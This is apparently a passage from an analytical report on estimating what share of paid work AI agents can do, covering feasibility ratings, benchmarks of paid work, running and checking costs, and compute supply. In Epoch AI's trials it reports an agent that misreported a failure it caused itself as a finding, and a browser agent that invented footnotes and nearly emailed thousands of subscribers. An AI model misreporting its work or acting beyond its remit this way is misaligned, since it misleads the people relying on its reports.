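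Tomei and Klein Teeselink note that some occupations rank high on one measure and low on the other. Railroad conductors and nuclear reactor operators have low beta scores, but much of their work involves monitoring instruments and following procedures, which developers can simulate and check. Microbiologists show the reverse pattern. These mismatches matter for the workers involved but have little effect on a national total. When Tomei and Klein Teeselink split occupations at the middle score on each measure and matched them to a large database of professional profiles, the two mismatched groups together held under 9% of positions.

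### Weaknesses of the method

RL cannot work without a meaningful score for each attempt, but averaging lets high ratings on other criteria offset the lack of one. The memo has almost no usable grader, yet it still gets a 50 because a model can produce it as plain text and the result is easy to inspect. A task that scored 1 on verification and 9 on everything else would get an index of 78, higher than any occupation in the earlier ranking.

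Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that each dimension captures something distinct, and that a task that is easy to check but impossible to simulate is no more trainable than the reverse. That second argument supports treating both conditions as necessary, which an average doesn't do. In describing the rubric, they also call simulability a prerequisite, but treat varied inputs and long chains of decisions as obstacles that training can overcome.

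Tasks that score high on one dimension tend to score high on the others, so extreme mismatches are probably uncommon. The exception is tool access, which has a correlation of only 0.03 with verification, so good tool access often raises the score of a task that is hard to grade.

An estimator can correct for this by requiring minimum scores for verification and simulability before looking at the average. If the minimum is 4 on each, at most about 42% of all tasks would remain, down from 56%, because at least a quarter of the tasks that pass the physical screen score 3 or less on verification. This would exclude the strategy memo but keep invoice reconciliation. The minimum of 4 is a judgement, but readers can see it and change it.

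These ratings are also hard to check against what has happened. Tomei and Klein Teeselink leave comparisons with expert ratings and observed automation to future work. In the earlier version, they found that a feasibility score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 2.9% relative fall in an occupation's job advertisements after ChatGPT's release, but the result was only marginally significant (p = 0.085). Even a firm result would not show whether agents had taken over any tasks. The index also tracks beta so closely across all occupations that it would be difficult to tell which of the two explained the fall.

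Records of AI use offer a more direct check, but Mouchel and colleagues point out that Anthropic's measure of how much people use Claude for each task automatically assigns zero to any task that the 2023 ratings labelled E0. Testing exposure ratings against that measure is therefore partly circular.

Yin and colleagues object that the approach is circular, since language models are rating what language models can do. The objection is weaker for the RL Feasibility Index because its questions are mostly about the task. For example, whether a program can check an invoice match depends little on how well the rater can match invoices. A model can still misjudge how an occupation works in practice, and Tomei and Klein Teeselink acknowledge that the model's biases may overlap with those in the older ratings. They also note that the index covers only US occupations.

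### From a score to a share

A score of 69 for reconciling invoices is a position on a scale, not a 69% chance that agents will learn the task or the share of it that they will do. Nobody has established the score at which training starts to succeed. Averages for occupations are even harder to interpret. An occupation that splits its time evenly between tasks that score 100 and tasks that score 0 has the same average as one that consists entirely of tasks that score 50, but agents might soon do half of the first and none of the second.

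A low score does not rule out automation either. The index rates how much RL could improve a model at a task, but a model may already do the task well because of the text it learned from, or may improve through transfer from training on other work. The strategy memo is a plausible example, since language models draft memos competently even though nobody has built a grader for good strategy.

A high score also does not mean that anyone will pay for the training. Tomei and Klein Teeselink observe that some high-scoring occupations are poorly paid, which makes it harder to recover the fixed cost of an environment package.

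For estimating the capable share, the scores are most useful for sorting tasks. An estimator can set aside the tasks that need a body, then mark the remaining tasks that meet the minimum on verification and simulability as trainable and the rest as uncertain. The next step is to choose a few tasks from each group that account for many hours of work and find out how well agents do them now. If agents already handle most of the sampled uncertain tasks, the minimum is too strict a guide to what they can do. If they fail at most of the sampled trainable tasks, the estimator needs a reason to expect that somebody will build the training environments in time.

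## Testing agents on samples of paid work

Ratings help an estimator sort tasks, but only a trial can show whether an agent finishes a task to an acceptable standard. Several organisations now collect assignments like those people do for pay, give an agent the instructions and files, and have people or another AI model judge the result. In early 2026, the best scores ranged from 4% on one test to 74% on another, so an estimator needs to know a test's criteria for success to interpret its scores.

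### How the tests work

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and added some from elsewhere. After review they kept 240 projects, which represent over 6,000 hours of work and more than $140,000 in fees. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. In one project that Epoch AI describes, the client supplied pictures of a set of earbuds and wanted a 3D model and five animations, which took the freelancer 60 hours. The median project took 11.5 hours, but a few very long ones raised the mean to 28.9.

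Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent passes if its work is at least as good as the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the percentage of projects it passes. Three evaluators vote on each project, according to *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the results page of Scale AI, a data company that helped build the test.

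When the test launched in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects, or 6 of the 240. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8%, or about 38 projects, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. With only 240 projects, sampling error alone gives the top score a range of roughly 11% to 20%. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since July, so the best agents probably pass more projects now.

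Some of the rise came from improvements in how the agents were set up. At launch, each agent could spend at most $30 per project. In July, each had up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised its drafts. The budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token (a unit of text). All three models in the July update had these advantages, but their scores still varied widely, so the choice of model also matters. Employers can set agents up in the same way, so the July scores are the better ones to use for a capable share.

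OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers more ordinary office work. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote its 1,320 assignments based on their own jobs. In one assignment, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a customer from a price list. The assignments take an expert 7 hours on average.

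For 220 of these assignments, other experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's. Nobody tells them which is which, although they may recognize a model's writing style. They choose the better one or call a tie, and the usual score is the percentage of comparisons that the model wins or ties. When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.1 had the top score, 47.6%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

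If two equally good professionals competed and the graders never called a tie, each would score 50% on this measure. A score near 50% therefore means that the model's work is about as good as an expert's on average, not that the model can do only half of the assignments.

APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, the training-data company that Foody runs. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 tasks, which take an expert about 2 hours each. In one task, the agent has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under EU law, and find the relevant documents among files about another client and privacy laws from outside the EU. A language model grades the answer against a list of facts it should contain. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score, 30%, in February 2026.

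A newer test of professional work, Agents' Last Exam, has 122 multi-step assignments, and one of its measures gives partial credit. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on this measure. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because Fable 5.2's score covers only 113 of the assignments and excludes nine in which a fallback model was used. The gap may help a buyer choose between the two models, but a forecaster can't derive a capable share from it, because the scores could be 20% and 25.5%, or 80% and 85.5%.

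The table compares the three tests for which Epoch AI gives scores from the same month.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of assignments | Mostly past freelance projects | Written by professionals | Written by professionals |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Grader | People | Experts in the occupation | AI model |
| Success | A client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's | Experts prefer it to a professional's work, or call a tie | It meets a list of requirements |
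| Top score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

### Why the scores differ so much

Much of the gap remains when the same model is tested on both benchmarks. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its GDPval comparisons but passed only 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index, where it ran at a lower reasoning setting.

Agents probably do worse on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval mainly because the two require different kinds of output. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, so it has a lot of 3D models, video, animation and architectural drawings. GDPval mostly involves documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle better. Agents on the Remote Labor Index also had to use free substitutes for some standard software, because programs such as Photoshop don't run on the Linux desktop that the testers gave them.

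In one project that GPT-5.5 failed, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The agent produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it delivered was crude and misshapen. Anyone who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work.

There is weaker evidence for the length of the freelance projects, which Epoch AI also points to. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three tests, yet its top score is well below GDPval's. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on Remote Labor Index projects that took people longer. An agent may fail at a music transcription that a skilled person can do quickly, yet finish in minutes coding that would take a person hours. Time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, are therefore a poor guide to how agents will do on this mix of work.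 Length may still matter within a single kind of work, since the long projects may happen to include more of what agents are good at.

The tests also differ in what they give the agent to work from. GDPval supplies everything the agent needs and little else, whereas APEX-Agents mixes the necessary documents with irrelevant ones. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context, performance fell. This difference may help explain why scores are lower on APEX-Agents than on GDPval. It can't explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, because those briefs are complete too. In all three tests, the agent gets one set of instructions and hands in one set of results, so it never has to find out what a client really wants over several conversations.

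Graders also apply different standards. Suppose both the expert and the agent make a pricing error in the quote for medical equipment, and the agent's error is smaller. A GDPval grader may prefer the agent's quote even though the firm could send neither. A grader may also prefer the expert's quote because it is neater, even though the agent's is usable. A preference score can therefore be higher or lower than the share of work an employer would accept.

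The Remote Labor Index resembles an employer's decision more closely, but its standard may be stricter than the market's. Mazeika and colleagues discarded more than half of the 550 projects they collected, partly to ensure professional quality, so the freelance work that remains may be better than what clients usually get.

AI graders can add a large error. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to match people's verdicts on earlier models. It then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, whereas people had scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so an AI grader may be good enough to track progress, but its scores shouldn't be used directly to estimate a capable share. The problem is probably smaller for APEX-Agents, where the grader mostly checks facts in a written answer.

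APEX-Agents used language models to help revise its tasks and make them harder, and Epoch AI could not tell how much the tasks now differ from ordinary work. A score of 30% on them may correspond to a higher score on a typical day's work in a bank or law firm. Epoch AI also suspects that agents would do better writing their own code than using the test's 79 special-purpose tools.

### Handing over the work at Epoch AI

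An employer can avoid some of these problems by trying agents on its own work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), staff member Anson Ho describes spending 30 to 60 minutes trying to get agents to do each of three tasks from his job.

He first had Claude Code rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. It quickly produced a working site, but many of the site's predictions differed vastly from the real model's. He then gave Claude Opus 4.5 survey data and had it write an article. After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, so many small errors remained that he would rather have started again.

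The agents did worst on the most routine task, copying a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. Ho normally spends about two hours on this. Claude struggled to copy and paste the text. ChatGPT's browser agent moved the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

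Ho put the chance that agents would manage each task by the end of 2026 at 5% to 10%, and expected it to reach 50% between late 2027 and early 2029. He didn't expect to lose his job then, because he would move on to work that agents still couldn't do. For instance, if Claude became better at preparing questions for a podcast, staff would still have to follow up on the guest's answers during the recording.

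Epoch AI later repeated the exercise on a larger scale. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), staff gave six models 11 tasks and judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

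An agent can score 65% on average and still have a pass rate of zero, for example if each task has 20 requirements and it meets exactly 13 of them every time. Even an agent that meets each requirement 95% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 20 in only 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰).

The missing requirements may also be the hardest. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output length limit too low, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. The rest of such a report might be fine, but a manager who trusted the report would draw the wrong conclusion.

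*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) found that these newer models still didn't meet the standard. The result slightly understates what agents can do, because Hong and colleagues had already removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do on the first try and that Epoch AI now partly automates. Any test that drops tasks once agents master them will have a low pass rate for longer than a test that keeps them.

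### From a pass rate to a capable share

A pass rate applies to a sample of assignments, while the capable share applies to all paid work. An estimator can get from one to the other by multiplying three quantities:

capable share = share of work that the test represents × pass rate on new assignments × share of the passed work that the agent does dependably

All three should refer to hours of work. The published pass rates count every assignment equally, whether it takes two hours or a hundred. An estimator who knows how long each assignment takes can instead divide the hours in the passed assignments by the total hours.

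Tests often represent a much smaller share of work than their names suggest. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 mostly digital occupations that account for a lot of pay. Together they earn $3 trillion a year, or about 30% of the roughly $10 trillion US wage bill. But some of that pay is for tasks away from a computer, conversations and tacit knowledge, all of which GDPval excludes. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It excludes customer service and tutoring, which need contact with clients, and search-engine optimisation, which takes too long to evaluate. Freelance projects are also easier to write down and hand to a stranger than most employees' work.

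Researchers can cover more kinds of work by drawing tasks from O*NET. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) uses almost 5,000 scenarios generated this way for nine occupations. But a single AI model, Kimi K2.5, wrote the scenarios, attempted them and simulated the software tools, and a language model graded the attempts. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged the results on more than 6,000 tasks derived from O*NET, all of them text-based tasks that a language model could address.

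Agents may have a lower pass rate on new assignments than on the test if developers have trained their models on tasks similar to those in the test. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching a student to the SAT, the American college entrance exam. All 480 APEX-Agents tasks are public, whereas 230 of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index are private. Keeping projects private stops developers from training on them, but not on similar projects.

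If a developer trains an agent on hundreds of realistic tasks about supplier invoices, the agent may become good at real invoices, and a high score on an invoice test would be accurate. But that score could overstate how well the agent handles insurance claims or payroll, for which nobody may have built a training environment. An estimator can check for this by testing agents on private assignments from several kinds of work and comparing the scores.

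Dependability matters because agents with the same pass rate can differ in how much work a firm can hand over to them. Suppose two agents each attempt 50 invoices and 50 supplier disputes, and each passes half of the 100 assignments. One gets every invoice right and every dispute wrong, so a firm can hand over all the invoices. The other gets half of each kind right, so the firm can't rely on it for either.

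Repeated attempts help to distinguish these cases. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts in AA-AnalystAgent, a test of analysis using real spreadsheets and reports. If all the questions were equally hard for the model, it would be right about 91% of the time on any one attempt (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625). If it always got some questions right and always got the rest wrong, its score on one attempt would also be 62.5%. Counting only consistent successes is closer to what an employer needs, although five attempts can't show whether an agent fails once in a hundred times. An agent's error rate should be compared with that of the people who do the work now.

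Suppose an agent passes 50% of the assignments in a test of office work, and an estimator wants to know how much of all paid work that represents. The table starts with 1,000 hours of work across the economy. The first step uses Epoch AI's estimate that people can do 34% of tasks remotely, treating it as a share of hours. The other percentages are invented for this example.

| Step | Calculation | Hours left |
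|---|---|---|
| All paid work | | 1,000 |
| Work that people can do remotely | 1,000 × 34% | 340 |
| Work similar to the test's assignments | 340 × 60% | 204 |
| Work the agent would pass at one attempt, if its pass rate falls from 50% to 40% on new assignments | 204 × 40% | 82 |
| Work the agent does dependably | 82 × 75% | 61 |

The agent passed half of the test, but the capable share is about 6%. Most of the reduction comes from the first two steps, which concern how much of the economy the test represents. Even if the pass rate stayed at 50% on new assignments and every pass were dependable, the capable share would be 10%.

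The calculation can also come out too low. It treats the 136 hours of remote work that don't resemble the test as work the agent can't do. If the agent could dependably do a quarter of those hours, the capable share would rise to about 9.5%. The calculation also leaves out partly automated work, such as a report that the agent drafts and a person finishes. Any estimate of the time saved on such work needs to subtract the time people spend checking and correcting, which is part of the running cost.

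## What it costs to run agents

An agent that fails most of its attempts can still be cheaper than a person, as long as each attempt costs little and somebody can quickly tell which ones worked. An estimator therefore needs the cost per success, which is the average cost of getting one acceptable piece of work:

cost per success = (computing per attempt + checking per attempt) × expected attempts + repair

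If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the employer keeps trying until one does, the expected number of attempts is 1 ÷ p.

An estimator who has no pass rate for the work can approximate p from the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, suggested in 2025 that an agent may have the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The chance of success then halves with every further time horizon that the task lasts:

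p = 0.5^(task length ÷ time horizon)

Suppose a task takes a skilled person 8 hours, and the agent's time horizon is 4 hours. Each attempt costs $20 in computing and $30 in checking, which is half an hour of a person's time at $60 an hour. The chance of success is 0.5², or 25%, so the employer will need 4 attempts on average, which cost 4 × $50 = $200. Paying a person to do the task would cost $480, so the agent saves an average of $280 even though most of its attempts fail.

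Checking accounts for $120 of the $200 cost per success, and computing for the other $80. If computing became free, the cost would fall to $120. Doubling the time horizon to 8 hours would save more, because the agent would need only 2 attempts and the cost would fall to $100.

The next table keeps the 4-hour horizon and assumes that computing and checking both grow in proportion to the length of the task.

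| Task length | Chance of success | Expected attempts | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50% | 2 | $50 | $240 |
| 8 hours | 25% | 4 | $200 | $480 |
| 12 hours | 12.5% | 8 | $600 | $720 |
| 16 hours | 6.25% | 16 | $1,600 | $960 |
| 40 hours | 0.1% | 1,024 | $256,000 | $2,400 |

The agent is cheaper than a person for tasks of up to about 13 hours. If computing were free, that limit would rise only to 16 hours, while doubling the agent's time horizon would raise it to 26.

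### What goes into an attempt

An agent's computing bill depends more on what it reads than on what it writes. In *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a review of research on agent costs, Liu and Li (2026) explain that each new request to the model includes the record of earlier steps, and that a coding agent's final answer is only a small fraction of the tokens it uses.

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, and each adds 1,000 tokens to the record. The model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step and 100,000 at the last, for a total of about 5 million, 98% of which it has read before. Over 200 steps it would read about 20 million, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the number of tokens read.

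Providers charge much less for cached text, which their computers keep in memory from one step to the next. Cached text makes up more than 85% of the tokens that agents use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (2026). Token counts therefore overstate the bill. But cached text still made up about 60% of the estimated cost in one set of agent records that Liu and Li cite. Unless developers prune the record as the agent works, computing costs will grow faster than task length, and the table above is too favorable to agents on long tasks.

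Costs also vary between runs of the same task, because an agent sometimes makes a mistake and uses many tokens recovering. A single cheap success can therefore mislead, so estimates should use the average cost over many runs, including failed ones.

Cost also depends on the model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found that Claude Fable 5 cost an average of $3.14 per task on its main set of tests. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that this was 50% more than Claude Opus 5, which cost twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol.

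A model that costs less per attempt may still cost more per success, because each failure takes up a checker's time. The model in the 8-hour example succeeds on 25% of attempts. If checking were free, a second model that cost a sixth as much, or $3.33 per attempt, would cost less per success if it succeeded on just over 4% of attempts. With $30 of checking per attempt, it would need to succeed on almost 17%.

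### Where the model fails

Ord based his suggestion on tests that used mostly software tasks, and he called the evidence suggestive. Gus Hamilton reanalysed the same data and found that a failure rate that falls during a task fits about equally well. If the rate does fall, an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

The two versions give similar costs for short tasks but very different costs for long ones. With a rate of decline in the middle of the range Hamilton found, the cost per success falls from $200 to about $154 for the 8-hour task, and from $256,000 to about $8,100 for the 40-hour task. The latter is still more than three times what a person costs. Few tests include tasks much longer than the time horizon, so there is little evidence to show which version is right.

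Neither version fits the results of the Remote Labor Index, where agents did no worse on longer projects. A pass rate measured on the work in question is a better estimate of p than the formula gives.

A more serious problem is that the calculation treats attempts as independent. An agent might have a 25% pass rate because it always succeeds at a quarter of the tasks and always fails at the rest. Retrying is then useless, so the employer's best policy is to let the agent try each task once and give the failures to a person, which costs $50 + 0.75 × $480 = $410 per task. The saving shrinks from $280 to $70, although the pass rate and the prices are the same. The employer can find out which case applies by running the agent on the same tasks several times.

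Employers can also repair a failed attempt instead of discarding it. If a person can fix the typical failure in 3 hours, or $180, one attempt plus repairs costs an average of $50 + 0.75 × $180 = $185, slightly less than repeated attempts. Repair is cheaper if it takes less than 3 hours and 20 minutes. Repairs can take much longer than a manager expects, as Epoch AI's Anson Ho found when he tried to correct an agent's article.

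The $480 for a person also needs adjusting, because a fair comparison includes the cost of the person's mistakes and of a manager checking the work.

### Will checking limit automation?

If computing keeps getting cheaper and people's time does not, checking will account for a growing share of the running cost. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a general theory of automation around this in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their theory, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and recorded knowledge accumulates, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly, if at all, because it depends on human attention and experience. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

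On this view, chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first because users can judge the results in seconds. Reconciling invoices is also fairly safe to automate, because someone can check the agent's matches against the purchase orders. A strategy memo costs almost nothing to generate but is very hard to check. Catalini and colleagues place such work, which is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, in the "Runaway Risk Zone".

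They expect competition to push many firms into using agents without proper checks, rather than leaving such work to people. For example, suppose the checker on the 8-hour task spends 10 minutes ($10) on each attempt instead of 30, and lets through a fifth of the bad ones. The checker now accepts 40% of attempts (25% good and 15% bad), so the firm needs only 2.5 attempts for each one accepted. Its apparent cost per success falls from $200 to $75, but 37.5% of the accepted work is bad.

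Careful checking is the cheaper policy if each bad piece of work later costs the firm more than about $333. If the cost falls on customers or the public instead, the firm has no financial reason to check carefully. Expensive checking would then limit how much good work agents do, but not how much work employers give them, so it would lower the capable share in a forecast more than the adopted share.

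Catalini and colleagues also argue that automation will shrink the supply of people who can check agents' work. People learn to judge work by doing routine tasks first, so a firm that stops hiring junior staff will later run short of senior ones. This seems plausible, but most of today's experts will still be working in five years, so the shortage matters more for forecasts of later decades.

The argument is weakest for repetitive work, where nobody has to check every item. If a clerk checks 300 invoices chosen at random and finds no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the agent gets fewer than 1% wrong. At $3 a check, this costs $900, or less than a cent per invoice across 100,000 similar invoices. Sampling doesn't help much with one-off work, or where a single rare mistake could be ruinous. The firm also has to repeat it when the agent or the invoices change.

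The grading programs that developers build for training can often check finished work too, for example by testing whether an invoice total matches the sum of its lines. Tasks that score high on verification in the RL Feasibility Index should therefore tend to be both easier to train agents to do and cheaper to check.

There is less reason to hope that a second AI model could check the first. Suppose an agent makes errors in 10% of cases. A checker that catches 90% of them leaves errors in 1% of cases, but one that shares the agent's blind spots and catches only half leaves errors in 5%. Catalini and colleagues warn that such shared blind spots produce false confidence. The AI grader for the Remote Labor Index passed more than twice as much work as people did, which shows that the danger is real. The theory would be much weaker if AI checkers agreed closely with experts on work that neither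 the agent nor the checker had trained on.

### How fast computing costs fall

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from no fall in cost to a 13-fold fall each year. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Emberson and Roodman (2026) found that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. They used five tests covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. At each date they looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score, counting both the number of tokens it used and the price per token.

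In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could reach a certain score on a science exam for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese summary of the report.

The fall is fastest just after a model first reaches a new score, averaging 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter after two years. Compounded over a year, these rates amount to a 75-fold and a 5-fold fall, respectively. Pplware suggests that the leader may be able to charge extra briefly, until competitors catch up, but Emberson and Roodman did not test this explanation.

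*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower fall in prices, of 5- to 10-fold a year, using tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall in 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers. The price of a given model fell by about 10% a year. After adjusting for the improving quality of the models on sale, the fall was about 52% a year, or 2.1-fold. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, increased token use faster than token prices fell.

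| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a fixed test score | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a fixed level of test performance | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | Posted prices, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold |
| Zhu | Posted price of the same model | 1.1-fold |
| Zhu | Price per completed task | None |

Much of the disagreement arises because the measures assume different kinds of buyer. Emberson and Roodman assume a buyer who wants the same performance every year and switches to whichever model offers it at the lowest price. Few firms do this. A firm that always moves to the latest model gets better work but may not pay less for it. Fable 5.1, for instance, cost $3.69 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, 18% more than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut one of its charges by 75%. Tom's Hardware attributes the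 increase to more expensive answers and reasoning.

All the quality-adjusted figures also depend on test scores, which developers can raise by training on similar questions. When Zhu removed the tests that showed signs of such training, the ranking of models stayed almost exactly the same, but the estimated price trend moved by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the original estimate of 0.73.

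Older figures need even more care. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* reported that the price per token fell 9- to 900-fold a year. People still cite these numbers, but Epoch AI has since said they aren't ideal evidence because they don't account for reasoning models or for work that benefits from longer outputs.

For a forecast of office work, a 5-fold fall is a safer assumption than a 13-fold one, because none of these tests resembles a week in an accounts department. The choice often matters less than it seems. In the 8-hour example, a 13-fold fall would reduce the $80 of computing to $6 after a year, and a 5-fold fall to $16. With $120 of checking, the cost per success would be $126 or $136, compared with $200 if computing didn't get cheaper.

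### Do the costs of new abilities persist?

Ord has also argued that recent progress makes the cost of inference, which means running a trained model, a lasting burden. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) presents his argument and responds to it. In Ord's view, reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, so users have to pay for longer outputs to benefit. Those outputs add to the running cost, whereas training is a fixed cost.

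Ord adds that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to improve performance. In charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model, 100 times more inference raised the score on a mathematics exam from about 20% to 80%. 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take two 100-fold increases in reinforcement learning, or 10,000 times more training.

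Epoch AI accepts that new abilities often need long outputs, but argues that these abilities don't stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about 3-fold in eight months, a rate of about 5-fold a year. Ord looked at the newest models at each date, so his comparison doesn't show how much cheaper the previous year's abilities have become.

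Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. It comes from a few points on charts whose horizontal axes have no numbers, and better training methods may have improved the returns since o1.

Epoch AI acknowledges that this reply has limits. Developers cut costs partly by training small models to imitate large ones, and these small models tend to be more brittle. They also do particularly well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in prices may exaggerate how much cheaper dependable work has become. Models below a certain size may also be unable to work as general agents.

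Both can be right, because Ord is describing the latest abilities and Epoch AI is describing abilities that have been around for a year or two. Forecasters therefore need to estimate the delay between when an agent can first do a task and when it can do it as cheaply as a person. Suppose an agent can first do the 8-hour task in mid-2027, at a computing cost of $5,000 per success. If the cost falls 10-fold a year, it reaches the $480 that a person costs in about a year, by mid-2028. If it falls 5-fold a year, this takes about a year and a half, until around the end of 2028. The real delay would be somewhat longer, because checking the agent's work adds to the cost. A delay of this size can decide a two-year forecast but makes much less difference to a five-year one.

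### How many agents the hardware could run

Even if agents are cheap, the supply of chips limits how many can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimated in October 2026 that the chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once using today's most capable models.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run at once from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside AI chips. That supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make, and agents rely heavily on the memory because it holds the cached record of each agent's work. From projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027, Li and Bye calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 the industry could produce. They then multiply by the number of agents that one such chip can run at once, counting each continuously running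 session of a model as one agent.

An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a 40-hour employee. Li and Bye therefore equate 33 to 171 million agents with about 140 to 700 million full-time workers. By comparison, the United States has around 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

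The supply could turn out smaller. Li and Bye note that slow data centre construction could delay the chips' use. Estimates of chip capacity are also uncertain. When Epoch AI later tested its index of chip performance on the Kimi K3 model, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Much of the hardware will also be used for other purposes, such as training new models. For their revenue estimate, Li and Bye assume only 20% of it serves paying users.

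None of these figures measures how many hours of human work agents replace. An agent may finish in one hour what takes a person eight, or it may run all night and produce nothing useful. Running more agents doesn't help with work that agents can't do. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* therefore treats the number of AI workers and how far they can substitute for people as separate questions.

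To convert agent-hours into hours of human work, an estimator needs the agent's speed and its pass rate:

human hours replaced per agent-hour = task length ÷ (agent's hours per attempt × expected attempts)

If each attempt at the 8-hour task takes the agent one hour, and it needs 4 attempts, each agent-hour replaces 8 ÷ (1 × 4) = 2 hours of human work. At this rate, 33 million agents running nonstop would do the work of about 277 million full-time employees. But they would also make 5.5 billion attempts a week. If each took half an hour to check, checking would occupy about 69 million people full-time, more than two-thirds of all American knowledge workers. Unless checking took much less human time, people would run out of time to review the work long before the chips ran out of capacity.

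The supply of chips also affects the price of running agents, but it is unclear whether it will push the price up or down. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* describes how a shortage would raise the price of the best models and move ordinary users to smaller ones. A glut is also possible. Li and Bye calculate that using even 20% of the projected hardware at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, while the revenue of leading AI companies will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold a year. If demand grows no faster than that, providers would have to cut prices or leave chips idle.

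## What it costs to build training environments

An environment package includes a copy of the software people use for the work, training tasks with their graders, quality control, and computing, each with its own price. The computing can cost about as much as everything else combined.

### What AI labs pay

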